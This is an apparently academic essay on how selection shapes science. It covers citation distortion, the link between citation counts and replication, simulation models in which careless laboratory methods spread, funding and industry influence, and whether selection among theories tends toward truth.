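Copying matters more if it spreads some findings and leaves out others. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced a single medical claim through all 242 English-language papers in the PubMed database that discussed it. The claim is that in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease, the muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein damages the fibres. Greenberg classified each of the 675 citations between the papers by whether it supported the claim.

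Ten of the papers at the centre of the analysis contained experimental data. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and six weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them and five or fewer in each of the other seven. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to these ten, about fifty each, compared with about two for each critical paper.

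Greenberg identified several ways in which citations had strengthened the claim without new evidence:

- **Amplification:** Papers with no data of their own repeated the claim and cited one another. Of all the chains of citations that supported it, 95% ran through four review articles by the same research group.
- **Diversion:** Three papers said that a study had confirmed the claim, although that study had found no beta amyloid or related protein in three of its five patients.
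- **Invention:** Some authors stated as fact what the papers they cited had only suggested. One such statement was that beta amyloid builds up before any other damage appears.

Researchers may have ignored the critical papers because they thought them poor, although Greenberg found serious weaknesses in the supportive ones. The supportive papers did not report how many fibres were affected, and they used tests that could not reliably distinguish beta amyloid from the larger protein it comes from. Distrust of outsiders cannot explain the whole pattern either, because two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four famous ones. When Greenberg simulated a literature in which every supportive statement also cited the critical evidence available at the time, five of the six neglected papers became as authoritative as the supportive ones.

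Greenberg chose this claim himself, so it doesn't show how common such distortions are. There is at least one other case with a similar pattern, in research on removing bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes an analysis of the papers cited by 51 studies of the operation. The studies' authors cited one another heavily, but an article that questioned whether the operation works received only two citations.

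### Citations and replication

Replication projects allow a broader test, because they repeat many published experiments chosen by fixed rules. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) used three such projects: one in psychology, one in economics, and one on social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*. They counted a finding as replicated if the new experiment gave a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original.

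Of the 80 papers, those that failed to replicate had received on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap stayed about the same after the replication results came out. Only 12% of later citations to the papers that failed to replicate mentioned the failure.

Before the replications, other researchers bet on which findings would hold up, and they predicted the results fairly well. The papers they expected to fail were also cited more. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journals accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, and that interesting results then attract citations, but they could not test this explanation. Citation counts are also so uneven that a few famous papers can greatly change the average for a group of 80.

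In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion from 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. They compared each paper's citations after the failure with the number expected from its earlier trend. The average fell from about 24 citations a year to about 21, a drop of 14%, and the effect grew over time. Other events, such as general criticism of a line of research, may have caused some of the decline.

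These two results conflict less than they seem to, because one compares different papers and the other compares papers with their own earlier citation counts. If a paper that fails to replicate receives 40 citations a year and one that replicates receives 24, the first would still receive 34 after losing 14%. Favourable citations may fall by more than the total. If 12% of the remaining citations mention the failure, as Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found in their sample, favourable citations would have fallen by about a quarter.

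Other studies have found little connection between citations and replication. Clark and colleagues describe two earlier analyses of a large psychology project, in which papers that replicated gained citations and those that failed to replicate lost them, but neither change was statistically significant. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that citations do not predict whether a psychology finding will replicate. No study in this debate has found a clear citation advantage for findings that hold up.

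Reliability is also hard to define. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports new tests of 274 claims from 164 papers, in which 151 of the claims (55%) replicated. But a claim can also be considered reliable if other analysts get the same result from the original data, or if it holds up under a different method of analysis. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* reports that these measures are only weakly related, with correlations between −0.23 and 0.30. Whether more reliable findings are cited more often may therefore depend on which measure a study uses.

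Many influential findings have no suitable replication to compare them with. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* identified 89 highly cited medical studies and found such a replication for only 24.

### Persuasion and sponsorship

A theory in a compulsory textbook can spread without being especially persuasive, because the number of adherents it gains is the number of people who encounter it multiplied by the proportion who accept it. If 1,000 students learn theory A and 10% accept it, it gains 100 adherents, while theory B gains only 60 if 200 students learn it and 30% accept it. Theory A has the higher fitness, although theory B is three times as persuasive.

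A sponsor, such as a ministry or a company that pays for research, mainly changes how many people encounter a theory. Good evidence can raise the proportion who accept it, but a large enough sponsor can outweigh that effect. Sponsorship does not always favour false theories. A ministry may require schools to teach plate tectonics because geologists have good reason to accept it, and the theory then spreads through schools because of evidence that persuaded a much smaller group of people.

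Persuasion and sponsorship can also reinforce each other. Greenberg obtained research proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health and found the same distorted citations in them, sometimes used to argue for funding. A claim that looks well established can attract money, which pays for more papers that repeat it.

Measuring persuasiveness alone requires giving every idea the same exposure. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with eleven AI language models in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* They showed the models random sets of 30 real papers, with citation counts hidden and authors' names replaced, and let them cite at most ten. The most-cited tenth of the papers received between 23% and 30% of the citations, compared with 15.6% if the models had chosen at random. Models from different companies favoured much the same papers. Eight human experts showed no such shared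 preference, though one person did most of their work. Citations can therefore become concentrated even when those choosing them cannot see which papers are already popular. It is unclear whether the models recognised better papers or had absorbed existing citation habits from their training.

### What citation counts measure

Citations do not measure a theory's uses and its adherents equally well, and a citation is a use only in a loose sense. *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (Bornmann and Leibel, 2025) describes a survey that asked 9,380 authors about particular works they had cited. Respondents said that 54% of the citations had had little or no influence on their research. The paper also reports that most studies find errors in 10% to 20% of citations.

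Bornmann and Leibel distinguish noise, which is random variation in what authors cite, from bias, which pushes citations in one direction. Citation counts can still be useful when they are noisy. If authors copy references without regard to content, copying multiplies the citations of rival theories by about the same factor on average. Luck can make a single paper famous, but it matters less when researchers add up hundreds of papers on each side. If authors prefer to cite supportive results, however, as they did with beta amyloid, a larger sample makes the measurement more precise but does not remove the bias.

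Counting a theory's adherents requires someone to read each citing sentence and judge whether it supports the theory. Greenberg did this and classified 636 of the 675 citations as supportive, 18 as neutral and 21 as critical. In that literature a simple citation count would have been a fair measure of how quickly the claim was gaining support, because almost all the citations supported it. But it would not have shown that independent laboratories had found no affected fibres in 28 of their 35 patients.

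## Selection among research methods

The four famous papers on beta amyloid did not report how many muscle fibres were affected, while the independent laboratories counted them. Such differences in method help determine which findings are available to a field, and methods pass between laboratories much as theories do. Since 2016, several researchers have therefore applied the idea of selection to laboratories' methods instead of their theories.

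Methods meet Lewontin's three conditions fairly easily. Laboratories vary in how many subjects they test, how they analyse their data and how much evidence they demand before announcing a result. Students learn these habits from their supervisors, and other researchers copy them from people who appear successful, which is called success bias. The habits also affect how much a laboratory publishes, and therefore who gets the jobs that allow them to train more students. Methods are also often easier to measure than theories. Anyone can look up a study's sample size, but deciding which theory its authors hold may take interpretation.

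*Five Models of Science, Illustrating How Selection Shapes Methods* (Smaldino, 2022) gives another reason for starting with methods. Darwin wrote that false facts do great harm because they last, while false views do little harm because everyone enjoys refuting them. Smaldino agrees that competition between theories is fairly healthy, since scientists share the logic they need to attack one another's arguments. But if the facts are wrong, scientists waste time arguing about how to explain something that isn't true.

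### A model without cheats

The best-known model is in Smaldino and McElreath's *The natural selection of bad science* (2016). In it, 100 laboratories test hypotheses that are either true or false. None cheats or tries to game the system, but they differ in power and effort. Power, *W*, is the probability that a laboratory gets a positive result when the hypothesis is true. It covers the whole investigation, not only the statistical test. Effort, *e*, runs from 1 to 100 and represents everything a laboratory does to avoid false positives.

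Effort takes time. In each step of the simulation, a laboratory starts a new study with probability

h = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀ *e*

Its false positive rate, the probability of a positive result when the hypothesis is false, is

α = *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*) × *e*)

The second formula reflects a trade-off between power and false positives. A laboratory could achieve perfect power by declaring every hypothesis true, but its false positive rate would then be 100%. More effort lets a laboratory keep its power high while accepting fewer false hypotheses.

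If a share *b* of the hypotheses are true, a study gives a positive result with probability *bW* + (1 − *b*)α. In the model, journals publish every positive result of a new study and no negative ones. The table applies the formulas to three laboratories with power 0.8, in a field where one hypothesis in ten is true.

| Over 100 steps | Effort 75 | Effort 15 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies started | 62.5 | 76.5 | 100 |
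| False positive rate | 5% | 20% | 67% |
| Publications | 7.8 | 19.9 | 68 |
| True findings among them | 5.0 | 6.1 | 8 |
| False findings among them | 2.8 | 13.8 | 60 |
| False discovery rate | 36% | 69% | 88% |

The false discovery rate is the share of reported positive findings that are false. It is high even for the most careful laboratory because most of the hypotheses are false. Out of every 100 hypotheses, that laboratory confirms, on average, 8 of the 10 true ones but also 4.5 of the 90 false ones.

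The least careful laboratory publishes 8.7 times as much as the most careful one. Speed accounts for only a factor of 1.6, and the rest comes from false positives that journals accept. If journals published negative results as readily as positive ones, most of the advantage would disappear. The careless laboratory also reports more true findings, 8 compared with 5, but readers cannot tell them apart from its 60 false ones.

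After every step, the program draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest of them. It then draws another ten, and the one with the highest payoff becomes the parent of a new laboratory. At first, payoff depends only on publications. The new laboratory inherits its parent's power and effort, with an occasional small random change.

When Smaldino and McElreath held effort constant and let power evolve, power and the false positive rate both rose to 100%, so every study produced a positive result. They consider this unrealistic because other scientists can measure at least some aspects of power and would object. Effort is much harder for outsiders to see. When Smaldino and McElreath fixed power at 0.8 and let effort evolve from a starting value of 75, effort fell to its minimum and the false discovery rate rose sharply.

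The result illustrates Campbell's law, named after the same Donald Campbell who defended blind variation. In 1976 he wrote that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort whatever it was meant to monitor. Smaldino and McElreath describe researchers who demonstrated this with the *h*-index, the largest number *h* such that a scientist has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. The researchers filled six fake papers with citations to their own work and posted them on a university server, and their scores on Google Scholar rose dramatically.

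Those researchers gamed the index deliberately, but the model does not require anyone to do so. Methods can deteriorate even if no scientist becomes less careful, as long as careless laboratories train more of the next generation. Giraffes' necks likewise grew longer because longer-necked giraffes left more offspring, not because individuals stretched their necks. The model's main assumption is that publications decide who founds new laboratories. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that the quality of a scientist's work and the esteem of colleagues also matter, and that in some fields these may be enough to keep standards high.

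### Penalties for failed replications

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, replication slowed the decline in effort but did not stop it from reaching the minimum, even when half of all studies were replications. They had set conditions that favored replication. All replications were publishable, whatever the result, and worth half as much as a new finding. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing it.

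The penalties fail because of how the model chooses parents. Suppose careful laboratories earn 8 points each, while careless ones earn 20 if nobody exposes them and −80 if somebody does. If 30% are exposed, the careless laboratories average −10, far below the careful ones. But only the highest-scoring of ten laboratories founds a new one. If five of the ten are careless, a careful one is chosen only when all five have been exposed, which has a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. Replication would work better if a method's average payoff determined how fast it spread. Smaldino and McElreath defend their rule by arguing that people at the very top of a profession have far more influence than those who are merely respectable.

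Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) tested the model itself in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*. Kohrt reprogrammed it from the published description before looking at the original code, and the original authors joined only later. The new program reproduced the main results but revealed an error in the original code. In the simulation that let the replication rate evolve, the original code used the starting value of 1% throughout instead of each laboratory's own rate.

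With the error corrected, the replication rate climbed to nearly 100% before it fell again. Replication was more rewarding at first, because a laboratory with effort 75 had a 12.5% chance of earning one point from a new study but always earned half a point from a replication. Leaving penalties aside, new studies earned more on average only once effort had dropped below about 3.6, where more than half of them gave positive results. The laboratories therefore went through a long period of careless replication, and effort ended up as low as before. Kohrt and colleagues doubt that an ordinary review of the code would have found the error.

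### Fifty years of low statistical power

As evidence that something like this happens in real fields, Smaldino and McElreath reviewed the history of statistical power, the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size. Jacob Cohen warned in 1962 that most psychology studies had too little power, and two papers around 1990 found no improvement. Smaldino and McElreath added later reviews, bringing the total to 44. These covered social and behavioural science research published between 1960 and 2011.

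Studies had an average power of 0.24 to detect a small effect, defined as a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups. They would therefore miss such effects about three times out of four. Average power showed no upward trend over the whole period. A study with about 80 people in each group has a power of 0.24, and raising it to 0.8 would take about 390 in each.

This history shows that warnings alone did not change what researchers did, but it is weaker evidence for selection. The model predicts that careful methods deteriorate, whereas the reviews found methods that were poor at the start and stayed that way. Selection could have kept them poor, but so could the expense of large samples or researchers' misunderstanding of statistics. Smaldino and McElreath note that researchers may also have deliberately chosen small studies to help their careers, and they say the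 available evidence is insufficient to tell these explanations apart.

### When careful work pays

In the original model, effort only ever reduces a laboratory's output. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, changed this by letting effort also improve a laboratory's choice of hypotheses. A laboratory that reads widely and develops theory can discard unlikely ideas before testing them. The probability that its next hypothesis is true is

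P(T) = (*b*₀ + *b*₁ × (*e* − 1)) / *e*

This equals *b*₀ at the minimum effort of 1 and approaches the higher value *b*₁ as effort increases. In the main simulation, *b*₀ was 1% and *b*₁ was 25%.

Effort then rose instead of falling, and false positives became rare, even without replication. When every laboratory could use the better hypotheses without putting in effort, methods deteriorated just as in the original model. Good hypotheses therefore protect a field only if careless laboratories lose access to them and so get fewer positive results.

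The protection has limits, because careless science always remains a second stable outcome. An example using Stewart and Plotkin's formulas keeps the same values of *b*₀ and *b*₁ and the original cost of effort. It assumes that laboratories detect every true hypothesis and that effort can reduce the false positive rate to 4% at best. A laboratory then publishes about 0.21 papers per step at effort 7 and 0.19 at effort 2, but 1.00 at effort 1, where it declares every hypothesis true. A careful laboratory that becomes slightly less careful publishes less, so small changes die out, but one that stopped checking altogether would publish almost five times as much. The good outcome therefore depends on methods changing in small steps.

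It also depends on using a single quantity for effort on theory and effort on experiments, so a laboratory in this model can't choose its hypotheses carefully and then test them carelessly. A laboratory that could do this would keep the benefit of theory and also collect false positives, and selection would presumably favour it. Whether good theory protects a real field may depend on whether the researchers who are careful about theory are also careful about experiments.

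Stewart and Plotkin found that replication alone could not prevent a field's decline but could help a field that had some theory. In one simulation, theory alone did not prevent the decline, but theory combined with a 10% replication rate did.

### Lotteries and open science

Other proposals leave hiring as it is and change journals or funding agencies, which can act faster than universities. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) adds funding to the original model. Each study costs one unit of funding, and a laboratory that runs out must win a grant before it can continue. As in the original model, laboratories with more publications are more likely to found new laboratories.

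Two of the changes they tested, publishing more negative results and catching more errors in peer review, are aims of the open science movement, which campaigns for more transparent research. Either change alone had to be almost perfect before it made much difference. Moderate improvements in both reduced the share of false findings in the literature, but only because reviewers kept more bad work out of print. The laboratories' own methods hardly improved. Even this result is optimistic, because in reality the same careless researchers would also be the reviewers.

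The choice of funding rule had a larger effect:

| Who receives the grant | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| The applicant with the most publications | False findings multiply |
| An applicant chosen at random | The decline is slower but ends almost as badly |
| The applicant with the lowest false positive rate | False findings stay rare, especially if grants are small |
| A random applicant, after excluding those with high false positive rates | False findings fall sharply, even with a lenient limit |

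A pure lottery can't counteract the pressure from hiring because it favours nobody, but a lottery with an entry requirement can. In many of the simulations, excluding only laboratories with false positive rates above 30% cut the false discovery rate by 60% compared with a pure lottery.

These results assume that funders can tell roughly how rigorous a laboratory is, although the original model depends on rigour being hard to see. The 2019 version also drops the assumption that careful work takes longer. Smaldino and colleagues admit that restoring it would probably weaken the benefits, since careful laboratories would again fall behind in the competition for jobs.

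*The Cultural Evolution of Science* (Wu, O'Connor and Smaldino, 2022), a review of such models, describes two further proposals. One is to audit laboratories at random and close the careless ones, which again requires auditors who can recognise carelessness. The other is to evaluate whole groups instead of individuals, so that a scientist would gain by training students well or by catching a colleague's mistake. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* supports the second with examples from animal husbandry and team sports, where people have rewarded groups to solve similar problems.

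### Risky and cautious science

Selection can also affect what kind of project laboratories attempt. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, adapted the model to compare cautious laboratories with risky ones. A cautious project succeeds 80% of the time and earns one unit of credit. A risky project succeeds less often but earns more credit when it does. The chance of success varies between risky laboratories, and many never succeed.

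Risky science did better under selection than its average credit suggests. With a reward of 10 for a risky success, risky and cautious laboratories won equally often, although risky ones could expect only about 0.5 units of credit per round and cautious ones 0.8. This is again because only the best laboratory in each sample founds a new one, and risky laboratories are more common at both the very top and the very bottom.

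For the same reason, stronger competition favoured risk-taking. The philosopher Kyle Stanford suggests the opposite, that competition for jobs makes scientists more cautious. Both effects could occur at once, because Stanford is describing the choices individuals make and O'Connor is describing whose students get hired. O'Connor adds that the model leaves out the pressure on young researchers to publish quickly, which might reverse the result.

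In O'Connor's model, risky science tended to spread when students of risky scientists inherited their supervisor's chance of success, but cautious science usually took over when each student drew a new chance at random. A student can more reliably continue a supervisor's work documenting salamanders than repeat a success like Einstein's. O'Connor presents this only as a possible explanation for the caution that some people see in modern science, and does not measure how well success actually passes from supervisors to students.

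The balance between risk and caution affects the supply of theories as well as findings. Stanford has argued that risky work is more likely to produce theories that nobody had thought of. If cautious laboratories displace risky ones, scientists may never get the chance to choose such a theory, however successful it would have been.

### Selection by industry

In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) describe a case in which the choice of method led to many deaths. In the 1970s cardiologists knew that an irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, preceded most heart attacks, and some proposed to prevent heart attacks with drugs that suppress arrhythmias. Bernard Lown at Harvard warned that the drugs could make arrhythmias worse, and his group judged them by whether patients survived. Others, including Joel Morganroth, judged them by whether the arrhythmias stopped, a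 test that took days or weeks instead of years and cost far less.

Drug companies funded researchers who used the faster method. When one researcher found potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Those who kept their funding published a great deal, wrote textbooks and advised regulators, and by the mid-1980s researchers without industry money were using the faster method too. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. Estimates of the deaths they caused range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands.

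Holman and Bruner argue that the companies did not need to corrupt anyone. Morganroth had held the same views before receiving their money. To show that choosing whom to fund can be enough to mislead a field, they simulated 20 researchers comparing a drug that worked 45% of the time with no treatment, which worked 50% of the time. Some researchers used methods that made the drug look better than it was. Companies paid for those researchers to run extra experiments, and newcomers were more likely to learn their methods from whoever ran the most experiments. With this funding, the community settled on no treatment, the better option, less often, although the funding never affected what any researcher believed or chose to test.

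The effect requires researchers to use different methods. If all the researchers in the model use the same unbiased method, companies have nothing to select. The effect also requires researchers to accept their colleagues' results without correcting for the methods that produced them.

Public funding made matters worse when the agency supported the most productive researchers, because industry money had already made some of them productive. Public funding helped when the agency ignored work that industry had paid for. In the real case, unlike in the simulation, a trial that measured survival eventually settled the question, and many industry-funded researchers had leading roles in it.

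### Evidence from real fields

The models show that careless methods could spread by selection. To find out whether this happens, researchers would need to know whether careless laboratories publish more, whether publishing more leads to jobs, and whether students keep their supervisors' habits. Wu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the models had so far led to relatively little new empirical work.

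The link between publications and jobs has the best support. Smaldino and McElreath cite a study of evolutionary biologists hired by the French research agency CNRS. New hires had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. Smaldino cites a study of more than 25,000 biomedical scientists, in which those who went on to lead laboratories had published more than those who left academia. There is also evidence that journals favour positive results. In registered reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the outcome, 61% of results failed to support the hypothesis, compared with an estimated 5% to 20% in the wider literature. Some of this gap may arise because researchers use registered reports to test hypotheses they already doubt.

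Other evidence shows scientists responding to incentives, which is a different process from selection. By 2016 Chinese institutions paid an average of $43,783 for a first-author paper in *Science* or *Nature*. Chinese submissions to *Science* had nearly quadrupled between 2000 and 2009, far too fast for one generation of laboratories to have replaced another. *The natural selection of bad science* describes a mechanism that works without such deliberate responses, but the two processes are hard to separate in practice.

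*Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability* describes evidence about the reliability of leading journals as a complement to the selection models. If leading journals publish less reliable work, and publishing in them advances careers, careless scientists should gain an advantage. But a comparison of journals doesn't show that students inherit careless methods, or that these methods have become more common.

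Leibel (2026) directly tested one part of the argument in *More Papers, Not More Output*. If selection favours scientists who write many papers quickly, each generation should produce more than the last. Leibel examined the first ten years of publishing by researchers in five fields at Western institutions. Those who started in 2011–2014 had their names on 22% to 46% more papers than those who started in 1996–1999, but the number of authors per paper had grown by 39% to 62%. When Leibel divided the credit for each paper among its authors, the change in output ranged from −9% to +8% across the fields. In further checks on more than 200,000 researchers, Leibel found no robust increase in any of the five.

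This counts against the simplest version of the story, in which young scientists publish more by taking less care over each paper. They seem to have lengthened their publication lists by working in larger teams. Smaldino and McElreath had already suggested that collaboration might be a response to the same incentives, since contributing a little to many projects produces a longer list than contributing a lot to a few.

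Leibel did not measure rigour, however. A laboratory's findings could become more or less reliable while its publication rate stayed the same. The five fields also exclude the social sciences, so the study provides little evidence about psychology, where much of the concern began. If most of the selection had happened before 1996, output might have stopped rising by then.

### What careless methods do to theory choice

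The models in this section concern findings, but scientists use findings to choose between theories. Suppose two theories each make ten predictions, all true for the first theory and all false for the second. With the original model's figures, laboratories with effort 75 would publish on average 8 confirmations of the first theory and 0.5 of the second. Laboratories with effort 1 would publish 8 confirmations of the first and 6.7 of the second.

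The true theory has sixteen times as many confirmations as its rival when laboratories are careful, but only 1.2 times as many when they are careless. If scientists adopt theories in proportion to their published support, the true theory still has the higher fitness when laboratories are careless, but a slight disadvantage elsewhere would cancel this advantage. If careless laboratories tested a quarter more predictions of the false theory, perhaps because a company paid them to, the false theory would collect more confirmations than the true one. Careful laboratories would have to test sixteen times as many for the same result.

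Scientists could therefore weigh the published evidence conscientiously and still choose badly. This weakens the contrast Smaldino draws between false facts and false theories. Rivals may enjoy attacking a false theory, as Hull also expected, but they need reliable findings to do it. For example, cardiologists who looked only at whether a drug suppressed arrhythmias had no results that could show it was killing patients.

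Some theories are more exposed to this problem than others. Smaldino and McElreath point out that small studies are most likely to yield false support when a hypothesis predicts a difference but not its size. Sea-floor spreading, by contrast, predicted a specific pattern of magnetic stripes, which a careless survey was unlikely to produce by chance.

If Stewart and Plotkin are right, precise theories also help keep methods sound, because they let careful laboratories pick out the hypotheses worth testing. A field without such theories may then have difficulty developing them, because careless laboratories do better there than careful ones, and their findings do little to help scientists tell a good theory from a bad one.

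## Whether selection leads to truth

Even if every laboratory produced sound findings, scientists would still have to use them to choose between theories. The main objection to the evolutionary account of science concerns that choice. It can be set out in steps:

1. Selection makes common whichever theories gain adherents fastest.
2. Scientists cannot compare a theory directly with the truth. They adopt it because of signs they can observe, such as its fit with the data, its simplicity and its usefulness.
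3. Selection therefore favours theories that show these signs.
4. It leads to truth only if theories that show the signs are more often true than theories that lack them.
5. The evolutionary model gives no reason to think that they are.

Scientists may still have good reasons to believe their theories, but those reasons have to come from outside the model, and Popper's philosophy does not supply them. Popper denied that scientists have good reason to believe a theory that has survived its tests, or even to expect it to survive the next one. He also regarded reports of data as conjectures, so on his view a successful test shows only that one set of conjectures agrees with another. He gave no convincing argument that such agreement makes either set likely to be true.

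Campbell accepted that natural selection has given animals eyes that mostly show them what is there, but he did not extend this argument to science. Animals whose eyes regularly misled them would have died out, whereas no similar process has made scientists trustworthy. If scientists can often rely on one another, Campbell wrote, it is because of fragile social systems that arose by cultural evolution.

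Even in animals, a useful belief can be false. Downes (1999), in *Can Scientific Development and Children's Cognitive Development Be the Same Process?*, reports an argument by the philosopher Stephen Stich about animals that eat many kinds of food. Suppose one berry in a hundred is deadly. An animal that believes every berry is poisonous is wrong 99 times out of 100 but only misses some meals, while one that believes every berry is safe soon dies, despite being right far more often.

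### Accuracy against appeal

An invented example shows how selection can favour the worse of two theories even when scientists care about accuracy. Let a theory's accuracy again be the share of test cases it predicts correctly, and let its appeal, also between 0 and 1, stand for everything else that attracts scientists, such as elegance or a famous author. Suppose that

fitness = 1 + *a* × accuracy + *b* × appeal

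where *a* and *b* measure how strongly each quality influences scientists. Theory A has accuracy 1 and appeal 0, so its fitness is 1 + *a*. Theory B has accuracy 0.5 and appeal 1, so its fitness is 1 + *a*/2 + *b*. Theory A is fitter only if *b* is less than *a*/2.

With *a* at 0.2 and *b* at 0.05, A's fitness is 1.20 and B's is 1.15. If A starts with 10% of the field, it passes half at step 52. If *b* is 0.15 instead, B's fitness rises to 1.25. A then loses its majority by step 54 even if it starts with 90%, although scientists in this second field still give accuracy more weight than appeal.

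The result also depends on how much the theories differ in accuracy. If B predicted 95% of cases correctly instead of half, A would be fitter only if *b* were less than *a*/20, or 0.01. Selection could therefore remove very inaccurate theories from a field and still fail to pick the most accurate of those that remain.

Appeal can also favour a true theory. Downes cites Miriam Solomon's argument that plate tectonics succeeded partly through ways of thinking that are not aimed at truth. But unless something makes true theories more appealing than false ones, appeal helps them only by luck.

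In the example, a theory can also be accurate without being true. The astronomer Tycho Brahe held that the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a stationary Earth. His system could give the planets the same positions in the sky as Copernicus's, in which the Earth moves. When rivals predict equally well, appeal alone decides between them, however much scientists care about accuracy. Nobody can check whether the winning theory is true except in a computer simulation, where the programmers decide which theory is true.

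### Whether the signs go with truth

Correct predictions have an obvious connection with truth, but other signs of a good theory have a weaker one. In *The Epistemic, the Cognitive, and the Social*, Laudan discusses four rules that scientists often use to judge theories. Under these rules, a good theory should explain the known facts in its field, explain facts of different kinds, explain why its rivals succeeded, and include its rivals as special cases.

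Laudan argues that these rules have decided important disputes. In the 1960s cosmologists gave up the steady-state theory, which said that the universe has always looked much the same, because it could not explain the faint radiation that reaches the Earth from every direction. Galileo objected that Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy could not explain why Jupiter has moons. According to Laudan, neither discovery contradicted the theory it helped to defeat. His third example is less convincing. He says that plate tectonics won because it explained the fit of the continents and the similar animals and plants on either side of the ocean, but Wegener's theory had explained both in 1912, and most geologists rejected it.

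Laudan argues that none of the four rules is a test of truth. Most true statements explain very little, and a false theory can explain a great deal. He also gives a general proof that broad scope cannot be what makes a statement probable, because a theory implies statements that are much narrower but at least as probable. For example, plate tectonics implies that Africa and South America were once joined. If the theory is true, that statement must be true as well, so it is at least as probable as the theory.

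The proof compares a theory with one of its own consequences, but scientists usually choose between theories that contradict each other. In that case, explaining more facts can be evidence of truth. Suppose two rival theories are equally probable at first, and each of five independent facts has a 90% chance of occurring if the first is true and a 30% chance if the second is. After all five are observed, the first theory is 3⁵, or 243, times as probable as the second, although none of the facts contradicts the second. Laudan replies to this kind of reasoning mostly with a joke about how much its defenders can digest. However, the calculation depends on estimates of how likely each fact is under each theory, which come from scientists' other beliefs, not from the evolutionary model.

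Laudan himself does not think science is in trouble, because he thinks scientists reasonably want theories that are broad and explanatory as well as true. If he is right, selection for breadth gives them something they want, whether or not it also gives them truth.

### Theories nobody has proposed

Scientists can only choose among the theories they have. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who explained the success of science by selection rather than truth (van der Merwe, 2023), pointed out that the best available theory may be the best of a bad lot. If three theories with accuracies of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 compete and appeal has no influence, the third will take over the field, even if a theory nobody has thought of has an accuracy of 1.

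Campbell makes a similar point about Newton's theory of gravity. The theory implies certain tides and certain paths for Mars and for a cannonball, and observation confirmed all of them. Concluding from this that the theory is true would be a logical fallacy, because other theories could imply the same things. Scientists can rule out only the few alternatives that someone in their community has spelled out, and Einstein's general theory of relativity was not among them until 1915. By 1925, Campbell notes, British astronomers and physicists had moved from overwhelming faith in Newton's theory to complete acceptance of Einstein's.

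Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory because they could think of no other good explanation of their evidence, and that a later generation then accepted an alternative that the same evidence would have supported equally well. He infers that today's fundamental theories probably have such unconceived alternatives too.

Peter Lipton, who also co-wrote the defence of blind guessing, replied to van Fraassen that the objection undermines itself. Scientists use their existing theories to rank new ones, so they can rank them reliably only if most of the existing theories are roughly true. But those theories were once new, and scientists chose them in the same way, so the truth must often have been among the candidates. The reply works only against someone who grants that scientists are good at ranking theories by their likely truth. A critic could grant instead that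 scientists are good at ranking theories by their predictions, which may require only that their existing theories predict well.

The size of the gap also depends on how well scientists guess. The lot will seldom be bad if existing knowledge guides them towards true theories, but it may leave out the true theory if that knowledge guides them towards theories their colleagues will accept.

### Convergence and diversity

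Biological evolution has no goal and usually produces diversity, whereas science, on the traditional view, converges on the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as an immediate tension in selectionist accounts of knowledge, and notes that Popper tried to keep both ideas but combined them uneasily.

Thagard rejected the analogy partly because genes survive by suiting a particular environment, while scientists judge theories by general criteria, such as how much they explain, that apply throughout science. But Hull, in a reply to Grantham, argued that the laws of nature are a fixed target. If he is right, selection among theories could still have a general goal.

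Campbell's examples suggest that lineages can converge if the same facts act on all of them. Killer whales are more closely related to bears than to sharks, but they came to resemble sharks because the same laws of hydrodynamics affect anything that hunts by swimming fast. Those laws also shaped the squid, which looks different partly because its ancestors had a different body. Languages diverge because nothing in their surroundings favours one over another. Campbell says that Portuguese is not adapted to Portugal, and that Romanian would serve just as well there with a dozen or so extra words for gathering cork. Whether theories converge should therefore depend on how strongly facts about nature affect their spread.

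But convergence does not prove that a belief is true. Campbell describes early city-states in places as distant as Egypt, China, Peru and Mexico, which he took to have developed largely independently. These city-states had very different gods and myths, but they all taught that people are rewarded or punished after death. Campbell's explanation is that such beliefs made people more willing to obey and to risk their lives for the group. Every city-state had this need, so the same belief could arise in each of them whether or not there is an afterlife.

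In *Classical Evolutionary Epistemology of Science Testifies Against Scientific Realism*, Kuzin takes biologists' arguments about whether natural selection is enough to produce progress and applies them to knowledge. Kuzin argues that they make selectionist models hard to combine with scientific realism, the view that successful mature theories are at least approximately true.

### Errors that use exposes

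Hull replies that scientists expose false claims because they have to build on one another's work. This makes usefulness a sign of truth, though an imperfect one, because using a theory tests only the consequences that matter to the user. Navigators can find their position at sea by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth. They would soon notice if their tables of star positions were wrong, but they could sail for centuries without discovering that the Earth is what turns.

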